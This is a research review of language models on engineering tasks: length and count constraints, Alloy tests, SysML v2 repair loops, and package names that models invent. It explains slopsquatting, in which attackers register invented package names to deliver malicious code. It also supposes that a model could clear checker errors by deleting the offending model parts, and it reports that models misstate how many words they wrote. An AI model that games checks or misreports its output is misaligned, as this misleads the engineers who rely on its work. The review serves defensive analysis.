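Recent models almost never get a small count wrong when it is the only requirement in the prompt. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Given one requirement at a time, the models passed about 100% of the tests for the number of sentences, 100% for the number of paragraphs and 99% for a bulleted list. A general inability to count to small numbers is therefore unlikely.

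### Lengths in words

Models fail to meet requested word counts in longer texts, and these failures have been measured most thoroughly on older models. In *LIFEBENCH*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (May 2025) asked 26 models for texts of ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words. They combined 360 writing tasks with the ten lengths and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"), making 10,800 prompts. Half of the tasks were in English and half in Chinese, for which they counted characters instead of words.

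Their main measure is a score, and readers can easily mistake it for a pass rate. It starts from the deviation D, the difference between the actual and the requested length divided by the requested length. For an exact limit, the score is

100 × exp(5D) if the text is too short, and 100 × exp(−2D) if it is too long.

When a prompt asks for 1,000 words, a text of 900 words scores 61 and a text of 1,100 words scores 82. The formula deducts less for texts that are too long because a reader can cut them. A model could therefore average 82 without ever producing the requested number of words.

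Even by this lenient measure, only three of the 26 models reached 60 on exact length limits. The best, o3-mini, scored 75.4, and its texts missed the requested length by 13% on average. Scores were far higher for one-sided limits. GPT-4o scored 49.1 for "equal to", 72.6 for "at least" and 97.0 for "at most", which any sufficiently short text satisfies.

Length was the main difficulty. o3-mini always scored above 80 at 128 words or fewer, but no model stayed above 40 at 4,096 words or more. With a limit of 8,192 words, more than 10% of replies on average avoided the task, for example by stopping early or declining to write so much.

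Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to state how many words it had written. In the cases they show in detail, the models exceeded short limits and understated their word counts, but wrote too little for long limits and overstated their counts. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the prompt regardless of how much it had written. An engineer should count test cases with a program rather than rely on a closing line such as "Here are your 25 test cases".

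The results for o3-mini are good evidence that word counts and loop counts are different problems. At medium reasoning effort, it was the best of 26 models at meeting a requested word count, scoring 97.0 when the limit was a minimum. At the same setting, it missed five of its six minimums for feedback loops. The experiments used different prompts and scoring, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

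Newer models control length better, at least in ordinary texts. GPT-5.5 scored 96.7% on word limits, which most of the models in LIFEBENCH could not have matched. That result does not show how well it would meet an exact limit of 8,192 words.

### The same request in other words

A model that scores high on one set of prompts can fail on very similar ones. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check. For each prompt, they had a language model write nine variants. Three reword the request, three add a compatible requirement, and three change a detail of the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

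Their measure, reliable@k, is strict. For a group of k related prompts,

reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise,

and the published figure is the average over all groups. With k = 1, it is ordinary accuracy. With k = 10, a single failure among the original and its nine variants costs the model the whole group.

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of the groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.6% and 27.9% on the same two measures.

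Part of this drop is expected because a model has ten chances to fail instead of one. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently with a probability of 4.1%, it would have passed all ten in about 66% of the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Both models did much better than that, so their failures must be concentrated in certain requests that fail repeatedly, while others succeed in almost any wording. This is useful to an engineer with a prompt template, because a template that works in several variations will probably work in more.

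GPT-5 passed the original and all three variants in 90.4% of the groups when the variants reworded the original, 88.7% when they changed the requirement or the task, and 86.5% when they added a requirement.

In a smaller experiment, Dong and colleagues varied only the word limit in 48 prompts. They tested every limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, as a minimum, a maximum and a rough target, on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures, and results were least stable for rough targets. A prompt that works for generating 20 test cases may therefore fail for 25, at least with a small model.

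Qwen3-8B's and Qwen2.5-7B's confidence ratings, given on a scale from 0 to 9, predicted which prompts they would pass barely better than chance. Generating several replies and using a program to choose one that passes was much more effective. With three replies per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were more reliable than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study, was with one reply.

### Many requirements at once

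An engineering prompt that specifies a count usually also sets a format and naming rules, and perhaps a list of permitted values and some things to leave alone. Vasileva measured the effect of adding more such requirements to a prompt. She used 36 types of requirement, all checked by fixed programs, and put between one and twelve in each prompt. One prompt with four requirements is for a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

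The average pass rate for a single requirement falls slowly as others join it. With k requirements in the prompt, it is close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each additional requirement lowers it to about 92% of its previous value. The chance of meeting all of them falls much faster. With eight requirements, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

The 5.7% is much higher than 41% to the eighth power, which is less than 0.1%, because the 41% is an average over very different models. Over the whole experiment, GPT-5.5 met about 80% of its requirements and Kimi K2.6 about 16%, and the strong models account for most of the complete successes. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in at least half of the prompts that had six requirements, but in fewer than half of those that had seven. For 12 of the 15 models, this rate was already below half at three requirements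 or fewer.

Pass rates fell further for counts than for most other requirements. The rate for the number of sentences fell from 100% when that requirement was given alone to an average of 54% over all prompts, and the rate for the number of paragraphs fell from 100% to 40%. The falls were smaller for a bulleted list, from 99% to 67%, and for the ban on a given word, from 98% to 90%. Vasileva attributes the difference to how long a model has to keep following a requirement. It can include a required word once, but it has to keep track of the number of paragraphs until the text ends.

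She found almost no sign that particular requirements interfere with each other. The failures are close to independent, except that requirements that depend on the same feature fail together. If a text has the wrong number of sentences, it also fails a requirement that the first letters of its sentences spell a given word. This exception matters for artefacts because a missing test case in a test suite, for example, could break a numbering rule and a coverage rule along with the count.

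The remedies she tried had small effects. Asking for a plan before the text made no consistent difference. Having the model check and revise its own reply raised the number of requirements it could handle by at most one. Allowing five separate attempts, of which only one had to succeed, raised that number by one or two. The five attempts increased the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, when independent attempts should have increased it by more than 50. A model that fails on a prompt is therefore likely to fail on it again, which is consistent with the clusters that Dong and colleagues found.

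The result may explain part of the decline that Mao and Chen attribute to nesting. GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 86.7% of their flat prompts, 49.3% of those with one level of nesting and 35.3% of those with three. Deeper prompts also seem to contain more requirements. The published sample of a flat prompt has one, and the sample with three levels has at least five. Between one level and three, the share of individual requirements that GPT-5.5 met rose from 59.8% to 66.9%, while the share of completely correct replies fell. One would expect this pattern if the deeper prompts contained more requirements but not harder ones.

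At the first level of nesting, however, the share of individual requirements that GPT-5.5 met fell from 95.2% to 59.8%. If the checker cannot find a section, every requirement inside it fails too, as with the missing bracket in the worked example.

### What carries over to engineering work

The three kinds of request differ in what a model must do to add one more unit, and this difference is a fair guide to which test results apply to a given artefact.

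| Request | What adding one more takes | How a program checks it | Engineering example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number of list items | One more entry | Parse the list and count the entries | 25 test cases |
| A length in words or characters | More text, with an ending in the right place | Count the words or characters | A requirement title with a maximum length |
| A number of structures in a graph | A new link, which may add none, one or many | Search the whole graph | A state machine with three cycles |

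The results for list items carry over best, and they are encouraging. They agree with the count ratios of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the state-machine experiment. However, the lists in these instruction tests are mostly short, with brief entries, whereas 25 mutants or test cases can run to thousands of words. The decline in LIFEBENCH at that length is a reason for caution, although it concerns words and is not a failure rate for list entries. Asking for the items in several smaller batches would keep each reply short but produce more duplicates between batches.

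Word-count results from general instruction tests apply least to engineering artefacts. Engineers seldom need a text of exactly 1,000 words, and a model that misses such a target may still return exactly 25 test cases. Character limits matter more, because many tools cut off or reject a field that is too long. They were the hardest requirement in IFHierBench, and even Claude Opus 4.6 failed about a third of them. One line of code can enforce such a limit, so there is little reason to rely on the model for it.

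The loop results probably apply to any requested count that is a property of the whole structure, such as the number of cycles in a state machine, independent routes through a network or distinct paths through a program. The evidence is thin because it covers two topics and models from early 2025. Current models may well do better, but the mathematical reason for the difficulty does not depend on the model. An engineer who needs a fixed number of loops can have a program count them and send the number back to the model with a request for a correction. The engineer can also specify the links that make up each loop, since the stronger models in the translation tests reproduced specified links without error.

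Vasileva's absolute figures should not be carried over to engineering, because engineers rarely set constraints such as forbidding the letter "e", but the multiplication of success rates still applies. If a model meets each of six independent requirements 95% of the time, it meets all six only 74% of the time. At 99% each, it meets all six 94% of the time. Moving a requirement from the prompt into a program can therefore help more than wording it better. Schoenberg and colleagues did this with the JSON format, and Irshad and colleagues did it with the redirection of transitions in their Stateflow repairs.

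## Alloy tests and SysML v2 models: languages with few public examples

JSON, Java and English are common in the text from which language models learn. Engineers also use languages with few public examples, such as Alloy, which expresses a system's rules in logic, and SysML v2, which describes a system's parts and the connections between them. Researchers often attribute models' syntax errors in these languages to this shortage. That explanation is hard to test, but experiments on both languages provide some evidence.

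### What an Alloy test is

An Alloy model consists of sets and relations. A model of a university's course system, for example, has a set of persons, a set of courses, and a relation "enrolled" that pairs persons with courses. A person can be a student, a professor, both or neither. The engineer adds requirements such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", first in English and then as a logical formula.

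The formula may not match the English requirement, and a test can reveal this. A test is one small, fully specified situation, labelled as allowed or forbidden by the requirement. A positive test contains a situation the formula should allow, such as one student enrolled in one course. If the formula forbids it, the formula is too strict. A negative test contains a situation the formula should forbid, such as the enrolment of a professor who is not a student. If the formula allows it, the formula is too loose.

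Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked language models to write such tests from the English requirements alone. They took 43 requirements from four student exercises: the course system, a photo-sharing network, a production line and a train station. For each requirement, they requested three positive and three negative tests, 258 in all. Every situation also had to satisfy the earlier requirements in the same exercise.

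A test had to pass four checks in turn:

1. Alloy can parse the test together with the exercise's sets and relations.
2. Alloy finds an instance, which is a situation that fits the test. A test that names two persons but sets the maximum number of persons to one has no instance.
3. The situation satisfies the earlier requirements.
4. The correct formula, which the researchers already had, allows or forbids the situation as the test predicts.

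### From 258 requested tests to 247 valid ones

Cunha and Macedo worked mainly with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Their longest prompt introduced Alloy step by step and contained five example tests. With it, 255 of GPT-5's tests parsed, all 255 produced an instance, 252 met the earlier requirements and 247 (96%) were valid. Two repeat runs produced 251 and 246 valid tests, according to the study's public repository, haslab's *Alloy-LLM-Testing*.

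The results were much worse with fewer examples and with other models:

| Model | Example tests in prompt | Parsed | Produced an instance | Met earlier requirements | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 255 | 255 | 252 | 247 (96%) |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 226 | 208 | 206 | 205 (79%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 137 | 120 | 119 | 118 (46%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 248 | 220 | 212 | 210 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 258 | 258 | 202 | 197 (76%) |
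| GPT-5 Mini | 5 | 188 | 183 | 179 | 174 (67%) |

Leaving out the examples also raised the cost from $3.56 to $4.20, because GPT-5 wrote more reasoning text before it answered and OpenAI charges for that text as output. The extra reasoning did not make up for the missing examples.

The models' tests failed at different checks. Every test from Claude Opus 4.1 parsed, but 56 of them broke an earlier requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 28 tests that failed because they had no instance, in some cases because it did not set the maximum size of a set. GPT-5 Mini wrote 70 that did not parse. A comparison based on parsing alone would therefore put Claude Opus 4.1 first, although it came third in valid tests. GPT-5 had an advantage because Cunha and Macedo refined the prompts on it before giving them to the other models, each of which they ran only once. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote only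 a handful of tests that parsed.

GPT-5's three runs with the long prompt produced 11 tests that did not parse, and all 11 contained the same mistake. When nobody teaches any course, the relation "teaches" is empty, and GPT-5 sometimes wrote the upper line here instead of the lower one:

```
teaches = none
teaches = none -> none
```

In Alloy, `none` is an empty set of single elements, but `teaches` contains pairs, so its empty value must be `none -> none`, an empty set of pairs. Alloy does not allow the two sets to be equated, even though both are empty. When Cunha and Macedo tried a prompt with Alloy's other notation for an empty relation, `no teaches`, GPT-5 sometimes combined the two notations into `teaches = no teaches`.

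This is a type error, although the study counts it as a syntax error. The upper line follows Alloy's grammar, so a decoder that enforced only the grammar would have allowed it. A short program, given the number of columns in each relation, could correct the error in every test.

The parsing figures in the published tables are based on the number of tests requested, not the number received, so a missing test would lower them just as a malformed one does. GPT-5 returned every test requested in its three runs with the long prompt. Of those 774 tests, 763 parsed, and Cunha and Macedo found that the other 11 each used the wrong empty set. Claude Opus 4.1 also returned every test, since all 258 parsed. It is less clear whether the other runs were complete. Cunha and Macedo attribute most of GPT-5's losses without examples to syntax, but they do not report how many of the 121 tests counted as failing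 to parse were actually returned.

### Complete sets of tests

Cunha and Macedo call a set of six tests for a requirement complete if all six are valid. This is a stricter measure than the share of valid tests because one invalid test makes the whole set incomplete. With the long prompt, 96% of GPT-5's tests were valid, but only 36 of the 43 sets (84%) were complete.

Even fewer sets would have been complete if the failures had been independent. A test was valid with probability 247/258, or 0.957, so all six tests for a requirement would have been valid with probability 0.957⁶, or 0.77, which corresponds to 33 complete sets. The 11 invalid tests in that run belonged to only seven requirements, each of which still had at least three valid tests. The clustering was more obvious when Cunha and Macedo asked for ten tests per requirement: 35 sets were complete, compared with about 28 expected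 from independent failures at the same rate.

Most of the tests that failed the last check came from requirements that people also misread. For "A professor cannot teach colleagues", GPT-5 got all nine negative tests wrong, three in each run. It took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, while the correct formula covers only professors who teach a course together. Many students made the same mistake, and the exercise database contains 312 different wrong formulas for this requirement. Rewording the requirement would probably help, but asking GPT-5 again would not.

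A complete set can still miss a wrong formula. The students' most common error with the enrolment requirement was a formula that bans all professors from enrolling, which gives the right answer on both earlier tests. A test exposes the error only if someone enrolled is both a professor and a student, or is neither. Cunha and Macedo ran GPT-5's complete sets against the wrong formulas that students had submitted. On average, sets of two tests missed 38.1% of these formulas, sets of six missed 9.9% and sets of ten missed 6.4%. These averages leave out the requirements without a complete set, which are likely to be the difficult ones, so the tests would probably do somewhat worse over all 43 requirements.

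### SysML v2 and its two kinds of checker

Systems engineers use SysML to record a product's parts, connections, requirements and behaviour. Version 1 consists mainly of diagrams, but version 2 adds a standard text form, so a language model can now write a system model directly as text. The Object Management Group, which maintains the standard, published version 2 as a formal specification in September 2025.

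Few public examples of SysML v2 text exist, far fewer than of Java or Python. *SysTemp* (Bouamra, Poisson and colleagues, 2025) counted fewer than 150. *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected 161 from teaching materials and kept 151 for SysMBench, a set of English descriptions with matching system models. More than two thirds of these concern vehicles and traffic. *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in INCOSE SysML v2* (Al-Shami, Vepsäläinen and colleagues, 2026) used 256 files from the language's official repository.

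Language models that write SysML v2 without help tend to borrow from SysML v1. Al-Shami and colleagues report that Cibrián, Olivert-Iserte and colleagues (2025), in *An agent-based approach for the automatic generation of valid SysMLv2 Models*, found version 1 syntax and keywords that don't exist in version 2. Language models can also use a real keyword as an ordinary name. One generated system model names an attribute "state", a word SysML v2 reserves for the states of a state machine.

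A parser catches all of these errors, but it misses names that point to nothing. The following definition is invented:

```
part def Door {
  part latch { attribute mass; }
  attribute totalMass = latch.weight;
}
```

The text is grammatically valid SysML v2, but `latch.weight` is an invented reference because the latch has a mass attribute and no weight attribute. An industrial modelling tool looks up every name before it loads the file, so it rejects `latch.weight`.

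LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues measured the difference between two ways of checking SysML v2 models in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (July 2026). They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 and Mistral Large 2512 each write a system model for all 151 SysMBench descriptions, producing 604 system models. They ran each one through a parser built from the grammar and through SysIDE, which also checks rules about names, types and ownership across the whole file.

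The parser accepted 369 of the 604 first attempts (61%) and SysIDE accepted 309 (51%). SysIDE accepted none that the parser had rejected, so it rejected 60 system models that had parsed, about one in six. Using only the parser would have overstated the number of usable files by almost a fifth.

LaVoie and colleagues also wrote ten files by hand that parse but break a rule of the language. SysIDE rejected all ten, nine of them for an unresolved name. These files show that the two checks differ, but not how often models make each error. The study does not break down the 60 rejected files by cause. Most of the failures on the first attempt, 235 of 295, were grammar errors.

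### A repair loop, step by step

A repair loop returns the checker's error messages to the language model and asks for a corrected version. In the SysML v2 study it works like this:

1. The language model reads the English description and writes a complete system model.
2. A control program runs SysIDE on the text.
3. If SysIDE reports no errors, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the control program builds a new prompt from the original description, the current text and the error messages, which give the line of each error.
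5. The language model writes a new version, and the loop returns to step 2.

LaVoie and colleagues write P for the description, Mₖ for the version after k repairs and Dₖ for SysIDE's messages about it. The next version is

Mₖ₊₁ = f(g(P, Mₖ, Dₖ)),

where g builds the prompt and f is the call to the language model. Only the latest version appears in the formula, so the language model does not see which corrections it has already tried.

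All 604 system models eventually passed, most of them quickly:

| Repairs | Newly accepted | Accepted so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 309 | 309 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 201 | 510 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 570 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 23 | 593 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 9 | 602 | 99.7% |
| 5–7 | 2 | 604 | 100% |

Each of the first three rounds of repair left about a third of the remaining failures unfixed. The experiment took 439 repairs, an average of about 0.7 per request, although one system model needed seven.

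The final figure of 100% does not show how much the language models differed in first-attempt rate (the share that passed before any repair). This rate was 82.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 41.7% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 41.1% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 39.1% for Mistral Large. Judged only by their scores after repair, the four would seem equally good at SysML v2. Scores for generated CAD programs can mislead in the same way when they include retries.

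The 100% also depends on how many repairs the loop allows. Because the loop stops at the first accepted version, extra rounds can only raise the success rate. With a limit of two repairs, the result would have been 94.4%. LaVoie and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 0.05^(1/604), or 99.5%, for descriptions like these and an equal mixture of the four models. An engineer normally uses one model, and for 151 successes out of 151 the same formula gives a lower bound of 98.0%.

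Language models do not always fix the errors reported to them. LaVoie and colleagues followed 1,502 error messages from one version to the next, and 240 (16%) reappeared. In 155 of those cases, SysIDE flagged the same text, so the language model had apparently not changed it. In the other 85, the language model had changed the text without fixing the error. Neither the length of the output nor the benchmark's difficulty level predicted how many repairs a system model would need. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about twice as many lines as the others and needed the fewest repairs.

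An earlier loop was far less successful. Bouamra and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write system models from five descriptions of bicycles and bicycle parts, with three examples in the prompt and a parser as the checker. After five steps, only one of the five system models was free of syntax errors. When a rule-based program first wrote a correct skeleton for the language model to fill in, four were free of them. Five descriptions are too few for a reliable rate, and the loops differed in their prompts and checkers as well as their models. Still, a repair loop evidently needs a model that can use the checker's messages. The earlier results on state machines suggest that the content of the messages matters too, because GPT-4o repaired the machines only when the prompt named the wrong transitions.

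### Errors that a repair loop cannot catch

A repair loop corrects only the errors its checker reports. SysIDE cannot check a system model against the engineer's intention, so it accepts one that omits half the description if the rest is consistent. As in the AUTOSAR example, a language model could also clear an error by deleting the part that caused it, and an empty package would presumably pass. LaVoie and colleagues did not compare the 604 accepted system models with their descriptions, and they say that acceptance does not guarantee a faithful model.

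Omissions are a risk on these descriptions. Jin and colleagues broke each generated system model into small claims, such as "the vehicle has a mass", and compared them with the claims in a reference model. The reference supported 71% of GPT-4.1's claims, but GPT-4.1 covered only 46% of the claims in the reference. The best F1 score among 17 language models was 62%, for Qwen3-32B. These figures are rough, because GPT-4.1 also did the grading and a good system model can differ from the reference. The language models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones in the repair study may leave out less, but nobody has measured this.

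A SysML v2 compiler can also accept a reference to an element that exists but is the wrong one. Al-Shami and colleagues took valid SysML v2 files and introduced faults that make no physical sense, such as giving a total mass the type of a force or connecting a mechanical port to an electrical one. They kept only the 1,402 faulty versions that still compiled. A repair loop that relied on that compiler would stop immediately on every one of them, without correcting the fault.

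Catching such faults requires a checker with more information, in this case a list of which ports and units belong together. Putting the rules in a language model's prompt may not be enough. Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B, a small model, repaired 0.6% of the physical faults without the rules and 1.9% with them. A program that applies the rules and returns an error for each violation would allow a repair loop to address these faults.

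### Do scarce examples cause the syntax errors?

If a model understands a task but has seen too little of the language, it should fail mainly on form, and a few examples should fix most of those failures. The Alloy results fit this prediction well. GPT-5 wrote 137 tests that parsed when given no examples, 226 with one and 255 with five. The examples made no such difference to the content. Of the tests that produced an instance, 98% were valid without examples, 99% with one and 97% with five. (Cunha and Macedo give 86% for no examples and 91% for one, but those are shares of the tests that parsed, including some that had no instance.) Even without examples, GPT-5 could evidently work out the right situations, but it often failed to write them in Alloy.

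The kinds of error are also consistent with a shortage of public examples. A language model trained on few examples of a language is likely to fall back on a similar one that is more common in its training data, as when it uses SysML v1 in place of v2. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* reports a similar problem. In 5.9% of the failures with few-shot prompts, the parser stopped at backticks, which mark blocks of code in Markdown, a common format for web text, but don't belong in a TLA+ file.

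Examples in a prompt can make up for missing training data, but they also show which of several possible forms the engineer wants. Cunha and Macedo required an unusual style in which a test spells out every set and relation, and their prompt without examples described this style only in a paragraph of English. They suggest that Alloy tests, as opposed to Alloy in general, are rare in the training data because most publications on Alloy do not use tests. They may be right, but examples also help with common formats, as they did with the JSON mutants in the state-machine experiment. The three Alloy prompts also differed in how much of the language they explained, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the examples alone.

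With the long prompt, the only mistake left in GPT-5's Alloy tests was an empty relation with the wrong number of columns, which appeared in 11 of 774 tests. A lack of examples doesn't easily explain this, because the prompt included a test with an empty relation and an instruction to match the number of columns. Cunha and Macedo's students often make the same mistake, so part of the difficulty probably lies in Alloy's notation.

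The scarcity of public examples also does not explain why models differ so much. All four models in the SysML v2 study could have learned from the same few public examples, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on the first attempt twice as often as the other three. Anthropic may have trained it on additional SysML v2 text, or it may be better at working out an unfamiliar grammar. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

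For weaker models, a few examples are often not enough. Llama 3.1 8B had the same five Alloy tests in its prompt as GPT-5, but almost none of its output parsed. In the TLA+ experiment, no specification generated from a few-shot prompt passed the behaviour checker.

Syntax is not always the main problem in a rare language. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined model-written annotations for VeriFast, a tool that uses them to prove that a program is correct. Of the 1,652 errors, 23% were syntax and type errors. Another 71% were in annotations that compiled but did not let VeriFast complete the proof, and examples of correct syntax would not remove most of these.

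Training experiments come closest to a direct test. From their 256 files, Al-Shami and colleagues produced 8,301 examples, most of them damaged files paired with the originals, and trained two small models on about two thirds of these. Before training, Qwen2.5 Coder 1.5B repaired 17.6% of the syntax errors in files held back for testing, even with the compiler's message in the prompt; after training, it repaired 90.7%. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B improved from 36.1% to 89.3%. More data clearly helped, but the test files contained the same 12 kinds of damage as the training files, so the models may have learned to repair little else. A repair also counted only if it matched the original file exactly, which probably made the untrained models look worse than they were.

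A better-controlled experiment would train copies of one language model on different amounts of SysML v2 and compare how many system models a tool accepts on the first attempt. An easier experiment would add examples to the first prompt and run SysIDE on the results. Jin and colleagues tried few-shot prompts, but they scored each system model by its similarity to a reference, and a file can score well on that measure and still fail to load.

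The evidence supports putting examples in the first prompt when an engineer uses a current model to write in a rare language. For GPT-5, examples doubled the number of valid Alloy tests and lowered the cost. They should cover awkward cases, such as an empty relation, as well as typical ones. A repair loop can then fix most of the remaining syntax errors and unresolved names, if it checks the file with the tool that will finally load it and not just a parser.

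## Software packages that do not exist

Python and JavaScript are common in training data, so current models seldom make syntax errors in either language. They can still name a package that is not in the language's public registry.

### Registries and strangers

A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can reuse, and a registry is a public store of packages. Python's main registry is PyPI, with about 857,000 package names in July 2026, and JavaScript's is npm, with about 4.2 million. A developer types `pip install` or `npm install` followed by a name, and the installer downloads the package and everything it depends on. Installing a package can run code its author wrote.

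If a model invents a package name, the install command normally fails with an error and the developer loses a few minutes. However, anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent, register one and upload malicious code under it. The next developer or coding agent to install the package on a model's suggestion gets the attacker's code and sees no error.

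This attack is known as slopsquatting. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson suggested the word in April 2025 in a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests. These logs record which missing packages people try to install, and so which names an attacker would most want to register.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!* They gave 16 models Python and JavaScript tasks and collected 576,000 code samples. About half of the tasks were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages.

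Package names were difficult to extract because only 7% of the output contained an install command, and an import statement gives a module's name, which can differ from the package's name. So Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages the code needed and which packages would be useful for the task. Most of the names came from these answers. They compared every name with January 2024 lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

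The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent names was 5.2% for the commercial models, which were all versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, with 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript.

Many invented package names recur when the same prompt is run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. The repeatable names are the most useful to an attacker. Few invented names looked like typing errors, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real name. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm.

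### Five models from 2026

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five newer models. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, covers 199,840 replies the models wrote in April 2026.

Churilov checked each candidate name against the live registries, using two separate interfaces for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both interfaces reported it missing in both rounds. If the package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the date of the model's reply, and still counted the name as invented if the package was registered after the reply.

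The results use two rates. The rate per mention, which the 2024 baseline uses, is the share of package references that are invented. The rate per generation is the share of replies with at least one invented reference. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and excludes replies that Churilov classed as refusals.

| Model | Per mention | Per generation | Refusals | Per generation, without refusals |
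|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

The differences per mention between Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini are not statistically significant. Some of the replies in the DeepSeek row may also not be from V3.2, because DeepSeek's interface returned the identifier of a later model during the run.

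### Why the two rates differ

The rate per generation is lower here because many replies name no package at all. The two rates are related as follows:

rate per generation = rate per mention × mentions per reply ÷ invented mentions per affected reply

Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times, which was 3.63% of its package mentions. It must therefore have made about 30,200 mentions in 39,969 replies, or 0.757 per reply. Replies with at least one invented mention contained 1.174 on average. The formula puts the share of such replies at 3.63% × 0.757 ÷ 1.174 = 2.34%, which matches the table.

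When replies name enough packages, the share of replies containing an invented package can exceed the share of packages that are invented. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PackMonitor* that 8.39% of the packages DeepSeek-Coder named were invented, while 11.60% of its replies contained an invention. For CodeLlama, 6.27% of packages were invented and 2.70% of replies contained an invention. Readers comparing studies therefore cannot substitute one rate for the other.

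GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by rate per mention but first by rate per generation because of its refusals. A refusal contains no package names, so it does not affect the rate per mention, but it counts as a reply without invented packages in the rate per generation. Without the refusals, GPT-5.4-mini drops from first to third by rate per generation.

Churilov also counted an empty reply or the word "none" as a refusal. The 2024 experiment instructed models to answer "None" when a question needed no code, so some of these replies may have been correct if Churilov kept those instructions. GPT-5.4-mini also ran at its lowest reasoning setting, to save money. Both rankings are weak evidence for choosing between these models.

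### Has anything improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024 and that the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, has closed the gap. The second point is well supported, at least for a leading open model. The first hides a split between the two languages:

| Model | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention | Python, per generation | JavaScript, per generation |
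|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 4.15% | 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 5.11% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 5.88% | 1.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.68% | 0.81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 3.85% | 0.59% |

Taken at face value, the models have improved in JavaScript and got slightly worse in Python. All five have a lower rate per mention in JavaScript than GPT-4 Turbo had in 2024, but a higher rate in Python than both GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%) and GPT-4 (4.05%). JavaScript was the harder language in 2024, with an average rate of 21.3% against 15.8% for Python.

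The effect of prompt source also reversed between the two years. Over the five models, 4.79% to 5.44% of package mentions were invented when a language model had written the prompt, compared with 2.28% to 3.10% when the prompt came from Stack Overflow. In the 2024 tables, the Stack Overflow prompts had the higher rate in 29 of 30 tests. In both years, prompts about recent topics produced more invented packages than prompts about older ones.

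These reversals may come partly from the difference in method. Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements in the code, without asking the models for lists of packages. One of the follow-up questions in 2024 required an answer beginning with a package name, even when the Stack Overflow question needed no package, which probably encouraged the models to invent names. The two studies share prompts and a unit, but they take package names from different kinds of text, so small differences between the 2024 and 2026 results mean little.

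### The names that all five models invented

The models invented 2,282 different package names, 104 of which came from all five models (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm). These 104 names are under 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions (42%). Fifty-four of them are one character away from the name of a registered package.

Shared names are useful to an attacker because one registration can reach users of several companies' models. Outsiders cannot register some of the 104, though, because four of the npm names are in a namespace that belongs to an organisation, and PyPI blocks some names.

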